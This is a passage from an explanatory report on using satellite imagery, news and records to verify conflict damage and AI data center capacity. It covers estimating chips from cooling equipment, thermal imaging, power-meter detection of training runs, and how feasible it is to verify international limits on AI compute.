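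Sentinel-2's 10 m pixels can show that something burned at a particular spot, but often not whether it was one building or three. A forger could have added two ruins beside a real one without the comparison exposing it, so the Post counted only one structure wherever it had no high-resolution image, even if the Iranian image appeared to show more. Two outside researchers also checked the work.

The total is a minimum for damage up to April 14, but it is weaker evidence of how well Iran's attacks worked. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel who reviewed the images for the Post, saw no stray craters and called the attacks precise. But Iran had chosen which images to release and had little reason to publish its failures. Cancian also said that American commanders may have made empty positions look occupied, or let missiles hit unimportant targets to save interceptors.

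Iranian media published both the faked radar base image and at least 109 images that passed the Post's checks, so it would have been a mistake either to trust them all or to reject them all because of their source.

### Whether the restrictions were justified

Planet said it wanted to prevent adversaries from using its images to attack allied troops and civilians. This concern is serious because a recent image can show where aircraft are parked, and an image taken after a strike can help an attacker decide whether to strike again. According to Militarnyi, some administration officials and members of Congress suspected that Iran had used commercial images to choose targets.

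Columbia Journalism Review, however, found no evidence that Iran had used images from an American company. Several outlets reported that Iran received targeting data from Russia and images from China. Militarnyi reports that Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, said competitors quickly offered pictures of the same places after the American companies stopped supplying images. The restrictions also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon, where people use the images to assess harm to civilians.

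Sam Lair of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, who had checked the Post's analysis, thought a two-week delay would solve the targeting problem and guessed that embarrassment explained the indefinite delay. A two-week delay protects most things that move, but it protects a damaged radar less well because a two-week-old image may still show whether crews have repaired it. The government therefore had some reason to want a longer delay while the war continued. But that reason is strongest for images of military bases and does not justify withholding images of a whole region.

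Even a short delay in releasing images makes independent checks less useful. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told Columbia Journalism Review that these checks matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while the facts are still in dispute. Planet's original four-day delay was longer than that. Early in the war, commercial images helped journalists show that the United States had probably carried out a strike on a school that killed 175 people, which the Pentagon initially disputed. A government at war should not decide alone which images of the war are too dangerous to publish.

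### What a treaty body should conclude

A treaty body that buys commercial images should assume that it may lose access to some of them in a crisis, when it needs them most. Planet's first restriction began three days after the IAEA used a commercial image to identify damage at Natanz. If the strike had come a week later, the agency might have had to ask for an exception or find another supplier.

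Buying from several companies helps only if they don't all respond to the same government. Suppose each of three suppliers has a 20 percent chance of withholding images in a crisis. If their decisions are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.8 percent, but if all three follow Washington, it is 20 percent. Suppliers in allied countries may not be independent enough. Kelevitch (2026) writes in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* that in July suppliers under European export controls delayed images of the Gulf of Oman after a formal American diplomatic request. Chinese companies would be less likely to follow Washington, but their own government could pressure them to withhold images.

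Owning a satellite would give a treaty body more control, though it would still need a country to license the satellite and someone to launch it. Common Space, a nonprofit, is trying to build one outside American jurisdiction for journalists and humanitarian groups, but it still has to raise the money.

A cheaper remedy would be to write access into the agreement. A new treaty could extend the old rule against interfering with states' satellites to commercial suppliers, and forbid the parties to block or discourage sales to the treaty body. The security argument for withholding images is mostly about public release, so a government could delay publication and still give inspectors the images under secure conditions. States that fear leaks would object, and a party at war might break its promise. That would violate the treaty, whereas no such rule bound the United States in 2026.

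The body should also record which images it could not get. Planet may later be able to release withheld images from its archive, but Vantor may have none to release if nobody was allowed to order an image of the site. A report of "no indication" of a violation would be very weak evidence of compliance for a period without images.

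## Finding and measuring AI data centers

Researchers already use commercial satellite images to measure AI data centers, the buildings where companies train and run large AI models. Most of the sites they have measured are in the United States, where companies tend to announce these projects and have to apply for permits. The results therefore show how much researchers can learn from images when the owner is not hiding the building and nobody is withholding the images.

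### Why AI needs such large buildings

Training an AI model means running huge amounts of text or other data through it and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers. Researchers measure this work in operations (single additions or multiplications) and call a site's capacity to do it computing power. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that researchers often use as a unit for comparing sites, can do up to 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 8-bit number format common in large training runs.

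In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 30 percent of its top speed, a single H100 would take about 53,000 years to complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations. Companies therefore divide the work among tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, which work best close together because they have to exchange results constantly. Nearly all the electricity they use turns into heat that the building has to remove.

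Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, is the largest by power on the list kept by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the industry. Its computing equipment draws 1,037 megawatts. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will need about as much electricity as the population of Seattle and cost $32 billion, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. In November 2025, Epoch AI projected in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* that if trends continued, the largest training run two years later could use the equivalent of about 2.5 million H100s, more than twice the computing power of any site now on the list.

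### What a data center looks like from above

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) describes the visible parts of data centers that draw at least 50 to 100 megawatts. The table summarizes them.

| Part | Purpose | Appearance from above | What can mislead an analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data hall | Holds the chips | Very large building with a flat, often pale roof | Warehouses look similar |
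| Substation | Takes power from the grid | Gray concrete yard with transformers and metal frames | May serve a neighbor, or be indoors |
| Gas turbines | Main power at some sites | Large units in rows with round exhaust stacks | Many sites get their power from elsewhere |
| Backup generators | Emergency power, usually diesel | Rows of small, thin rectangles without fans | Resemble shipping containers |
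| Chillers | Remove heat from the cooling loop | Boxes, often with a grid of small fans | Water-cooled ones are usually indoors |
| Cooling towers | Release heat to the air | Blocks with a few large fans | Other cooling equipment also has large fans |

Images with a resolution of 50 cm show most of a data center's outdoor equipment, but counting the fans on a chiller takes 30 cm or better. Epoch AI's *Methodology* relies on finding cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation together, because warehouses and factories seldom have all three on the same scale as a data center. A big hall with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

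The parts also vary between countries. In the UAE, substations may be indoors because of the heat. In China, a plain rectangular building often covers them, although cables still come out of it.

The Federation's study divides construction into eight stages: clearing the site, planning the data halls, laying foundations, putting up the steel frame, roofing, cladding, installing the cooling equipment and substations, and commissioning. Free images with 10 m pixels are sharp enough to date the clearing and the roofing. Sharper images of the foundations may show how many rows of equipment the hall will hold, which is hidden from above once the roof is on.

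Large sites open one building at a time, so a single site can be at several stages at once. An analyst who wants to know how much computing power is available on a given date has to work out when each building opened.

### Ajman: a company's claim against the images

The study's first case is a data center that the Emirati company Khazna is building in Ajman, UAE. The company announced a 100-megawatt site with 20 halls of 5 megawatts each. On October 15, 2024, it said construction had begun. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed ground, so this claim was accurate. A sharper image from a month later shows that the line was the beginning of a road.

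On April 21, 2025, Khazna said that the "steel structures" were complete. The study disputes this with an April 3 image that shows parts of the foundations missing and bare ground to the east. The image was taken 18 days before the claim, so it cannot by itself show what was standing on April 21. Later images make the case much stronger. In late May and June, workers were still covering the foundation layer with what looks like concrete. On August 22, the metal frame was only nearing completion, and the foundation at the eastern end was still exposed.

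The study acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures" than the frame of the whole building. But if it meant the whole frame, Khazna made the claim at least four months before it was true.

The company also pushed back its dates. In October 2024 it promised to start operating by the third quarter of 2025, although most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. In the April update where it exaggerated the steelwork, it said it expected to complete the first phase in December 2026, a delay of more than a year. An analyst who read only the announcements would have learned about the delay but not about the state of the building.

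### Colossus: substations, cooling and turbines

The second case is Colossus, the data center that xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, which has a published capacity of 200,000 AI chips. The study identified the parts of this working site and compared them with public records.

xAI's Colossus data center has three substations. In July 2024 the local utility published a marked-up Google Earth image that listed one at 8 megawatts and another, then still planned, at 150 megawatts. The third looks about the same size as the second, so an analyst could guess that it also supplies about 150 megawatts. This guess fits the utility's May 2025 announcement that xAI was receiving 150 megawatts and had asked for another 150, for which a substation was under construction. The method worked only because the utility had published the capacity of a similar substation nearby.

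Cooling equipment provides a second estimate of a site's power. Colossus has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, which Epoch AI used to estimate its power at roughly 200 to 500 megawatts. The published figure of 300 megawatts falls inside that range, but the range is so wide that this is a fairly weak check.

The best-known discovery at Colossus came from aerial photographs. In 2024, the authorities offered xAI permits for 15 temporary gas turbines. Opponents commissioned a flight over the site to check, and photographs showed 35 turbines by April 2025. After public complaints, xAI began to remove turbines, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October 19, 2025, shows 12 turbines.

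The study notes that a sharp satellite image could also have supported the count of 35 turbines. Turbines are large and stand outdoors, and the permit set a number to compare the count with. Counting them is therefore much more like counting missile silos than estimating what is inside a building.

### From cooling equipment to power

Epoch AI measures sites by working from the cooling equipment to electrical power, and then from power to chips. Analysts first identify the type of cooling unit in an image with a resolution of about 30 cm, then count the units and their fans. A statistical model, based on the specifications of hundreds of products, estimates how much heat each unit can remove from the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor area. Two formulas convert the result into power:

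computing equipment power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total site power = computing equipment power × facility overhead

The cooling overhead accounts for the heat that the cooling units remove from lighting and power supplies. The facility overhead covers everything at the site that is not computing equipment, including the cooling. Epoch AI normally sets it at 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, which run efficient sites, and at 1.4 for others.

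One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across. The model estimates a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts from these figures. A permit document gives the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute. The industry's standard conversion is about 4.4 kilowatts of cooling for every 3 gallons a minute, which gives a capacity of about 212 megawatts.

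Product specifications suggest that the true capacity of a cooling unit could be between half and twice what Epoch AI's model predicts. Where Epoch AI could compare the model's estimates with another figure, such as one based on a known number of chips, the estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. But Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on the same figures, so this range probably makes the model look more accurate than it is. Epoch AI's further analysis found that an estimate of computing equipment power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. If the estimate is 240 megawatts, the true value is probably between 170 and 340 megawatts.

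Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much bigger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI at first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which it recognized as unrealistic for a building of that size. If the error had been half as large, the estimate might have seemed plausible. The model also doesn't cover Amazon's standard data center, which has no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as equipment uses more power in the same space.

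For these reasons, Epoch AI checks the cooling estimate against other sources where it can. At Abilene it had six sources, including reports of the site's power and models based on its cooling and chips. Their estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Air quality permits are particularly useful because they list the backup generators, which often have enough capacity to run the whole site. But companies increasingly install too few generators to do this at the largest sites, so this check is becoming less reliable.

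### From power to chips and training runs

The number of chips follows from the power available for computing:

number of chips = total site power ÷ facility overhead ÷ power per chip

The power per chip has to include the chip's share of the server and network equipment. An Nvidia server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 per chip. Epoch AI adds 14 percent for the rest of the computing equipment, which brings the total to between 1.4 and 1.5 kilowatts per chip.

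The table applies this to the range of estimates for Colossus. For illustration, it assumes that every chip is an H100 using 1.4 kilowatts and that the facility overhead is 1.25. It also shows how many operations a 90-day training run could use if it occupied the whole site and the chips averaged 30 percent of their top speed:

operations = number of chips × top speed × 0.3 × 7,776,000 seconds

| Total site power | Power for computing | Chips | Operations in 90 days |
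|---|---|---|---|
| 200 MW | 160 MW | 114,000 | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| 300 MW | 240 MW | 170,000 | 8 × 10²⁶ |
| 500 MW | 400 MW | 286,000 | 13 × 10²⁶ |

The middle estimate of 170,000 chips is 15 percent below the 200,000 that xAI has published, which is close for an estimate based on rooftop fans. But the range is so wide that if an agreement limited training runs to 10²⁷ operations, an analyst could not tell from the cooling equipment alone whether a 90-day run at this site would break the limit. A 180-day run would use twice as many operations without changing how the building looks.

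The chips may also not be H100s. Epoch AI often infers the type from the chips the owner had bought by the time a building opened, allowing three months between sale and installation. Epoch AI's estimates for four sites show that the type makes a large difference. The figures for the Chinese site come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. The last column is the third divided by the second.

| Site | Power for computing | Computing power in H100s | H100s per MW |
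|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,237 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 1,175 |
| Amazon, New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 789 |
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | 170 MW | 81,000 | 476 |

Amazon's site draws the most electricity but has less computing power than two of the others, because Amazon uses its own chips. At Horinger's ratio of computing power to electricity, 240 megawatts would support the equivalent of 114,000 H100s, and at Abilene's it would support 297,000. Not knowing which chips a site uses adds about as much uncertainty as the range of cooling estimates for Colossus. If both the chips and the cooling are uncertain, the site could have the equivalent of 76,000 to 495,000 H100s.

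New chips can also increase a site's computing capacity faster than its power supply grows. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that by the third quarter of 2028 the site's electrical power for computing will rise by two-thirds, from 237 to 395 megawatts, while its computing capacity will rise 4.5-fold. Counting only cooling towers would miss most of that growth.

Epoch AI calculates a site's cost from its estimated power, assuming $38 billion for each gigawatt of computing equipment, of which $26 billion pays for servers and networks and $12 billion for land and construction. A site with 240 megawatts for computing would cost about $9 billion. Because the cost is derived from the power estimate, it is not independent evidence of the site's size.

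### Pilz and Heim's doubts

In late 2024 the researchers Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Pilz and Heim thought it difficult to determine the number, type or power consumption of chips. The Federation responds in its study that optical images cannot show chips but can independently confirm what a company has built and support broad estimates of capacity.

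Pilz and Heim's objection still holds for the type of chip, because the roof hides the chips and Epoch AI identifies them from sales records and company statements. Epoch AI's checks answer much of the objection for power, at least at sites with visible cooling. But the cooling indicates capacity, and average consumption is typically only 60 to 80 percent of that. The number of chips depends on both the power and the type, so the estimate is no more reliable than the less reliable of the two.

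The two sides also have different purposes. An estimate that may be 40 percent off is very useful to a utility planning its grid or a group checking a turbine permit, but much less useful to a government that wants to know how many advanced chips a rival has acquired.

Optical images can reveal slightly more about whether a site is running than the study suggests. The study describes them as poorly suited to this because a finished building hardly changes and parked cars show only that staff are there. But Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* cites colored artifacts on the cooling fans as strong evidence that two buildings were operating. Satellites often record the colors of an image a fraction of a second apart, so a turning blade appears in a different place in each color and leaves a colored fringe. The fringe shows that the fan was turning at that moment, but not how hard the chips were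 working.

Such judgments often combine several weak signs. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes an entry in which Epoch AI concluded that 110,000 Nvidia chips were operational based on three signs: the turbines looked connected, there was little construction around them, and Elon Musk had posted about the site.

### Measuring the heat

Thermal images could show more directly whether a data center is working. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) called infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed data centers because the chips produce so much heat. HotSat-2, which SatVu launched on March 30, 2026, takes thermal images with a resolution of up to 3.5 m. A cooling unit 10 m by 10 m would fill only a small part of one Landsat pixel but covers about eight HotSat-2 pixels.

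SatVu, which sells thermal satellite images, claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), an article for investors, that it can detect when a data center starts operating, often days or weeks before the operator announces it. SatVu also claims the images can show which substations and cooling units are under load, and whether the heat fits the operator's stated capacity.

The company published the article on January 13, 2026, when HotSat-1 had failed and HotSat-2 had not yet launched. The article gives no error rates. It says the monitoring works regardless of weather, which cannot be right for thermal images because clouds block them.

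Its example is a thermal image of a Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, most likely taken by HotSat-1 in 2023, according to Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. A Bitcoin mine is a good example of computers giving off heat, but the heat does not show what the computers are for, since a mine and an AI data center of the same size turn the same amount of electricity into heat.

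SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) describes HotSat-2's first published images, which showed energy sites in Cuba, India and Australia, not data centers. One captured a Cuban refinery on April 25, two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude oil. This supports the idea that thermal images can show a plant starting up, though it is a single case chosen by the vendor. The satellite began commercial operations in June, according to SatNow's *SatVu Begins Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Imaging Satellite*, so there has been little time to test it on data centers.

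Even a sharp thermal image is hard to convert into megawatts because it shows temperature but not flow, as with the water from Yongbyon's reactors. If a fan moves twice as much air, it removes the same heat at a lower temperature. Cooling towers remove much of their heat by evaporating water, so they can look cooler than chillers that are removing less heat. Repeated images of one site should be more informative, because a change from its usual pattern is easier to interpret than a single temperature.

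The investigative outlet Amenaza Roboto, in work published by the Pulitzer Center, used satellite temperature measurements to study heat from a data center at Pando, Uruguay. It compared the site from 2000 to 2013, before the data center existed, with the site from 2017 to 2025, when it was operating, and left out the years of construction. It used a nearby post office depot and a textile warehouse to control for climate change and the growth of the town. The analysis drew on more than 32,000 measurements and attributed part of the warming to the servers. The controls make this finding more convincing than a picture of a hot roof, but the method requires years of data and a known location.

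### Finding a site that nobody has announced

Epoch AI usually learns of a data center from a company announcement, a news report, a database or a social media post, and then looks for it in satellite images. For example, it learned from the *New York Times* of Amazon data centers in Mississippi, some of them in Madison County. Its analysts looked through images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and found buildings that matched those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

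They have also found sites by accident. While locating a Meta data center in an Ohio business park, they noticed an Amazon one and a Microsoft one nearby. Such finds depend on companies building near each other, which someone building in secret would avoid.

By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it had covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing power (90 percent confidence interval, 30 to 79 percent), up from 15 percent in November 2025. It listed 96 sites, whose computing equipment had a combined capacity of 15.1 gigawatts. Epoch AI calculates the percentage by comparing the computing power it has covered with that of all the AI chips manufacturers have sold. Nuclear inspectors have no equivalent total for undeclared uranium.

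Epoch AI's search, the most thorough public one, has yet to locate about half of the world's AI computing power, even though most owners are not trying to conceal it. The missing half is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI gives priority to large sites, mostly ones that opened in 2024 or later, and many chips are in smaller or older buildings.

According to the Federation's study, analysts probably could not find even very large data centers from images alone, because the buildings may be too generic and their features vary so much. The study describes automated detection as mostly conceptual, since a detector would need many training images and would have to distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings. Because data centers are rare, even a good detector would produce mostly false alarms. Most data centers would also be irrelevant to limits on AI, since AI accounted for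 less than a fifth of the electricity that data centers used in 2024.

Small sites are even harder to find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a state that splits a training run among separate clusters of 5,000 chips. It estimates that a cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. The assumptions used above for Colossus give nearly 9 megawatts, but either figure is too small to stand out. About 500 existing data centers worldwide already had more than 10 megawatts each, so a state could put a cluster in one of them without new construction. Some H100s are air-cooled, and a state could probably disguise the extra cooling. Chips' energy efficiency also improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so after four years the same computing power would need less than a sixth of the electricity.

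Splitting a 170,000-chip site into clusters of 5,000 would take 34 clusters and training methods that can cope with slow connections between them. It would also give outsiders more chances to find something. If each cluster had an independent 5 percent chance of discovery, the chance of finding at least one would be 83 percent. But if the clusters were inside ordinary data centers, the chance of finding each one from images alone could be close to zero, and the chance of finding any of them could still be very low.

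*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests only that optical and infrared images could help identify hidden data centers, especially when combined with inspections of suspect sites. It also points to the companies that supply data centers with specialized equipment. Their records could reveal a data center that looks like a warehouse from above.

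## Using imagery and news to verify limits on AI

Analysts can use satellite images to find a data center and measure the building, but they cannot see what its chips compute. Most of the limits on AI that researchers and campaigners have proposed apply to that computing, so how much images and news could help with verification depends on which limit governments choose.

### Five kinds of limit

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set numerical limits. The strictest would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, while the two loosest would allow up to 10²⁷, a thousand times as many. Two proposals would also limit processing speed, to 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰ operations per second. An H100 performs just under 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit number format, so these limits equal the speed of about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s.

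The table compares the main kinds of limit with the evidence that outsiders could collect.

| Limit | Images | News and records | What neither shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on data center size | Buildings, cooling units, substations | Permits, grid connections | Exact computing power |
| Register of large chip clusters | Large buildings missing from the register | Chip sales, imports, owners | Where each chip is now |
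| Ceiling on training computation | The most a site could do in a given time | Company statements, papers, leaks | How many operations a run used |
| Halt to some training | Whether a site that should be off is running | New models, hiring, staff accounts | What a busy site is computing |
| Ban on certain military uses | Weapons, bases and exercises | Tenders, military journals | Whether a person or a program made a decision |

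A cap on size is the easiest of these to check, especially if the agreement states it in megawatts, because the cooling equipment gives a usable estimate of electrical power. But a cap in megawatts lets a site's computing power grow whenever the owner installs better chips. A cap on computing power avoids that problem, but checking it requires knowing which chips are inside.

If there is a register of data centers, analysts who find a large one that is not listed have probably found a violation. But the register may also have to cover very small clusters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would allow more than 16 H100s together only in monitored facilities. Two ordinary servers hold 16 H100s, and no satellite could find them.

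A ceiling on training computation is harder still to verify. With the assumptions used earlier for Colossus, a 100-megawatt site would hold about 57,000 H100s. If all of them worked on one training run, they would pass 10²⁴ operations in about eight hours and 10²⁷ in about eleven months. An image can show that a site is too small to exceed a high ceiling by a certain date. But almost any large data center could exceed a low ceiling within a day, so analysts can't judge compliance from the size of the building.

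Satellite images and news are least useful for verifying limits on military use of AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither the US nor China has explained how their understanding would work. A drone looks the same from above whether a person or a program picks its target. Tenders might show what kind of software an army wants to buy. Inspectors could examine the software, but the army could install a different version after they left.

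### Telling training from ordinary use

A data center that has stopped training models may stay just as busy answering users' requests, and give off just as much heat. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether training could be distinguished from this other work using a meter on the site's power supply. During training, the chips alternate about once a second between computing and exchanging results, which draws less power. Users' requests arrive irregularly, so answering them doesn't produce this steady rhythm. The rhythm drifts when a chip overheats or a network link slows down, so the researchers used a method from sonar that can follow a drifting signal.

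In simulated data, the method recognized at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. The best disguise the researchers found hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87 percent of the disguised runs, with a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent. In small-scale tests, disguised training needed roughly two to four times as much computing.

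These results are promising, but nobody has yet repeated them with measurements from a real data center. Other machinery with a similar rhythm would set off the alarm. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent would produce about three a month if inspectors ran the day-long test continuously at 100 sites.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second. A satellite passes only a few times a day, and the cooling system probably smooths out changes that fast before they reach the roof. This kind of evidence therefore requires the state to let someone install a meter. Thermal images would be more useful for checking a simpler rule. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require operators to switch off chips whose use inspectors could not verify, and warm cooling units at a site that should be off would be strong evidence of a violation.

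### The place of satellites in the proposals

Early proposals relied on satellites more than later ones. In 2024, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, by Wasil and colleagues, listed remote sensing among the methods a country can use without anyone's permission. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, dated November 2024 and posted online in June 2025, recommends tracking chips "rather than hoping to detect secret data centers". They argue that such sites may be hard to find, that several small ones can train a model together, and that only a few companies make the chips. Inspectors would count the chips at declared sites and install cameras to make sure none left.

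*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (July 2025) proposes a six-layer scheme that gives satellites an even smaller role. The layers are security features built into chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. It treats satellite images and open sources as less robust supplements to these. Separating satellites from national intelligence is somewhat artificial, since any serious intelligence agency would use them. The ranking is reasonable for declared data centers, where instruments inside the building can show far more than satellite images, but it is less convincing for undeclared ones, which must be found before anyone can install instruments in them.

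The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt work on AI far more capable than people, produced the draft treaty of November 2025. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to locate the world's AI chips and move them into monitored facilities. To find the chips, the coalition would combine supply-chain records, intelligence, open sources, electricity data, whistleblower reports and inspections of suspicious sites. Scher and colleagues, who drafted it, acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

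Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work into monitoring known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the size of a forbidden cluster falls. They write that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, because a site that size needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. At 1 megawatt the chillers resemble those of a hospital or hotel, and chips drawing 100 kilowatts fit in a 12-meter container.

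The evidence for the 10-megawatt figure is thin because it comes from a single analysis. The researcher Joshua Clymer's image classifier recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four. The classifier was also given images that someone had already chosen. The Federation of American Scientists considered searches without that help and thought analysts probably could not find even very large data centers from images alone. So 10 megawatts is better understood as the size at which an analyst might recognize a data center in an image than as the size at which the analyst would find it. Koopmanschap and Barten themselves accept that if a state is hiding its sites, nobody can rule out a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

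### A suspected 100-megawatt site

News and records could make up for some of this weakness by helping analysts decide where to look. Suppose an agreement requires states to register every cluster of more than 10,000 H100s. A local newspaper reports that a little-known company has applied for a 100-megawatt grid connection for an industrial park where the state has registered no cluster.

Analysts would start with the records. They could look for planning permits, job advertisements for data center staff, and orders of chillers, transformers or servers in customs data and tenders. Software could do some of this searching. *aml for ai as a verification mechanism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a tool that searches Ukraine's public procurement website to help estimate how much computing capacity the country has.

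The percentages below are invented. They assume that 5 percent of such grid applications come from unregistered AI data centers.

| Evidence | If an AI data center | If something else | Chance of an AI data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid application | | | 5% |
| Imports of large chillers | 60% | 15% | 17% |
| Advertisements for data center technicians | 50% | 10% | 51% |
| Image of a large hall with chillers and a substation | 95% | 80% | 56% |
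| Inspectors find AI chips inside | 98% | 0.5% | 99.6% |

The image barely changes the probability, because almost any company that imported chillers and hired data center technicians would build something that looked like this. Analysts still need the image because the company might have abandoned the project after ordering the equipment, and only an image or a visit can show that the building exists. The image also shows inspectors the location and lets analysts estimate the power from the cooling units. If the newspaper reported the application early, there may be a year or more before the chips arrive.

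A 56 percent chance is enough to justify asking the state about the site, but not accusing it of anything. The state might reply that the site is a Bitcoin mine, which would be quite plausible. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. A closer look at the image might help a little, because a Bitcoin mine can stop during a power cut and so seldom has rows of backup generators. But some of the largest AI sites also have few generators.

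An inspection could settle the matter in a day. Mining machines use chips that are useless for AI, so inspectors only have to open a few machines. If they find AI chips, the state has broken the registration rule. Inspectors do not have to reconstruct what the chips computed to establish this, which is a major advantage of a register over a ceiling on training.

If the state refuses entry, satellite imagery can at least be used to watch for an attempt to empty the building. About 57,000 H100s fill some 7,100 servers, or about 70 truckloads at 100 servers each. By comparison, Iran's most highly enriched uranium could probably have left on a single truck.

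The example depends on a free local press and public permits, which are common in the United States and much rarer in China. An agreement that relied on open records would subject the United States to closer monitoring than China. American negotiators would be unlikely to accept this unless their intelligence agencies could supply the missing information about China.

Knowing the building's owner may not be enough either. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips rented in Southeast Asia. A satellite image of such a data center doesn't show who is renting the chips, so verifying a limit on what each country may train would also require rental records.

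### How far the nuclear comparison holds

AI chips, like nuclear material, are scarce and hard to make, but in some ways they are easier to track. Many countries have uranium ore, but according to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore record nearly every new chip.

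They would have more trouble with the chips that companies have already sold. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace much of the rest but would still leave about a million unaccounted for. If those were H100s, they would fill about 17 sites of 100 megawatts each. Most of the missing chips are probably in small businesses and universities, but a rival could not be sure of that.

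The comparison fails once the chips have been used, because training a forbidden model leaves no physical trace on a chip, whereas enriching uranium leaves particles that inspectors can collect years later. Scher and Thiergart propose relying on records instead. The operator records what the chips did, inspectors rerun some of the recorded work to check it, and the operator then has to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

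If the limit on computation is low, records of chip use have to be extremely accurate. In 90 days, 57,000 chips provide about 123 million chip-hours. At 30 percent of top speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations would use 38 percent of those chip-hours, which would be hard to overlook. A run of 10²⁴ would use only 0.4 percent, so the operator would have to account for at least 99.6 percent of the chip-hours to rule one out. Nuclear accounting has a similar problem at very large plants, where small measurement errors can add up to enough material for a bomb.

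There are very few innocent reasons to enrich uranium to 90 percent, but an AI data center has thousands of lawful uses, some of which involve training. Heat from the cooling units shows that a data center is running, as warm water does at Yongbyon, but data centers are expected to run, so the heat isn't evidence of a violation.

Late discovery is also a bigger problem for limits on AI than for nuclear safeguards. Inspectors who find hidden uranium can seal it or take it away. A trained model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. If inspectors discover the data center after training has finished, they can close it but still will not know how many copies of the model exist. To prevent a forbidden model, they would have to find the site during construction or training.

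### Small sites and existing buildings

Developers may not need a large data center for a large training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if training across many small sites continues to improve, large runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses a simulation to argue that developers could already break every proposed ceiling with clusters too small to require registration. The largest real experiments are much smaller than the simulated runs, so the results at that scale are uncertain. Rahman thinks chip registers, whistleblower programs, surprise inspections and ordinary intelligence work could together restore control, a combination in which satellites have almost no part.

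Electricity records might work better than images here. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) estimates that a cluster of 16 H100s with its cooling draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American homes. Most businesses use much less power at night, so the cluster would stand out if it had its own meter. Utilities have found smaller loads. Sacramento's utility searched for cannabis growers by looking for homes that averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts. In British Columbia, growers were stealing power at up to about 4,000 sites, and the utility cut the theft by more than 80 percent after comparing the power it sent down each line with what the meters recorded.

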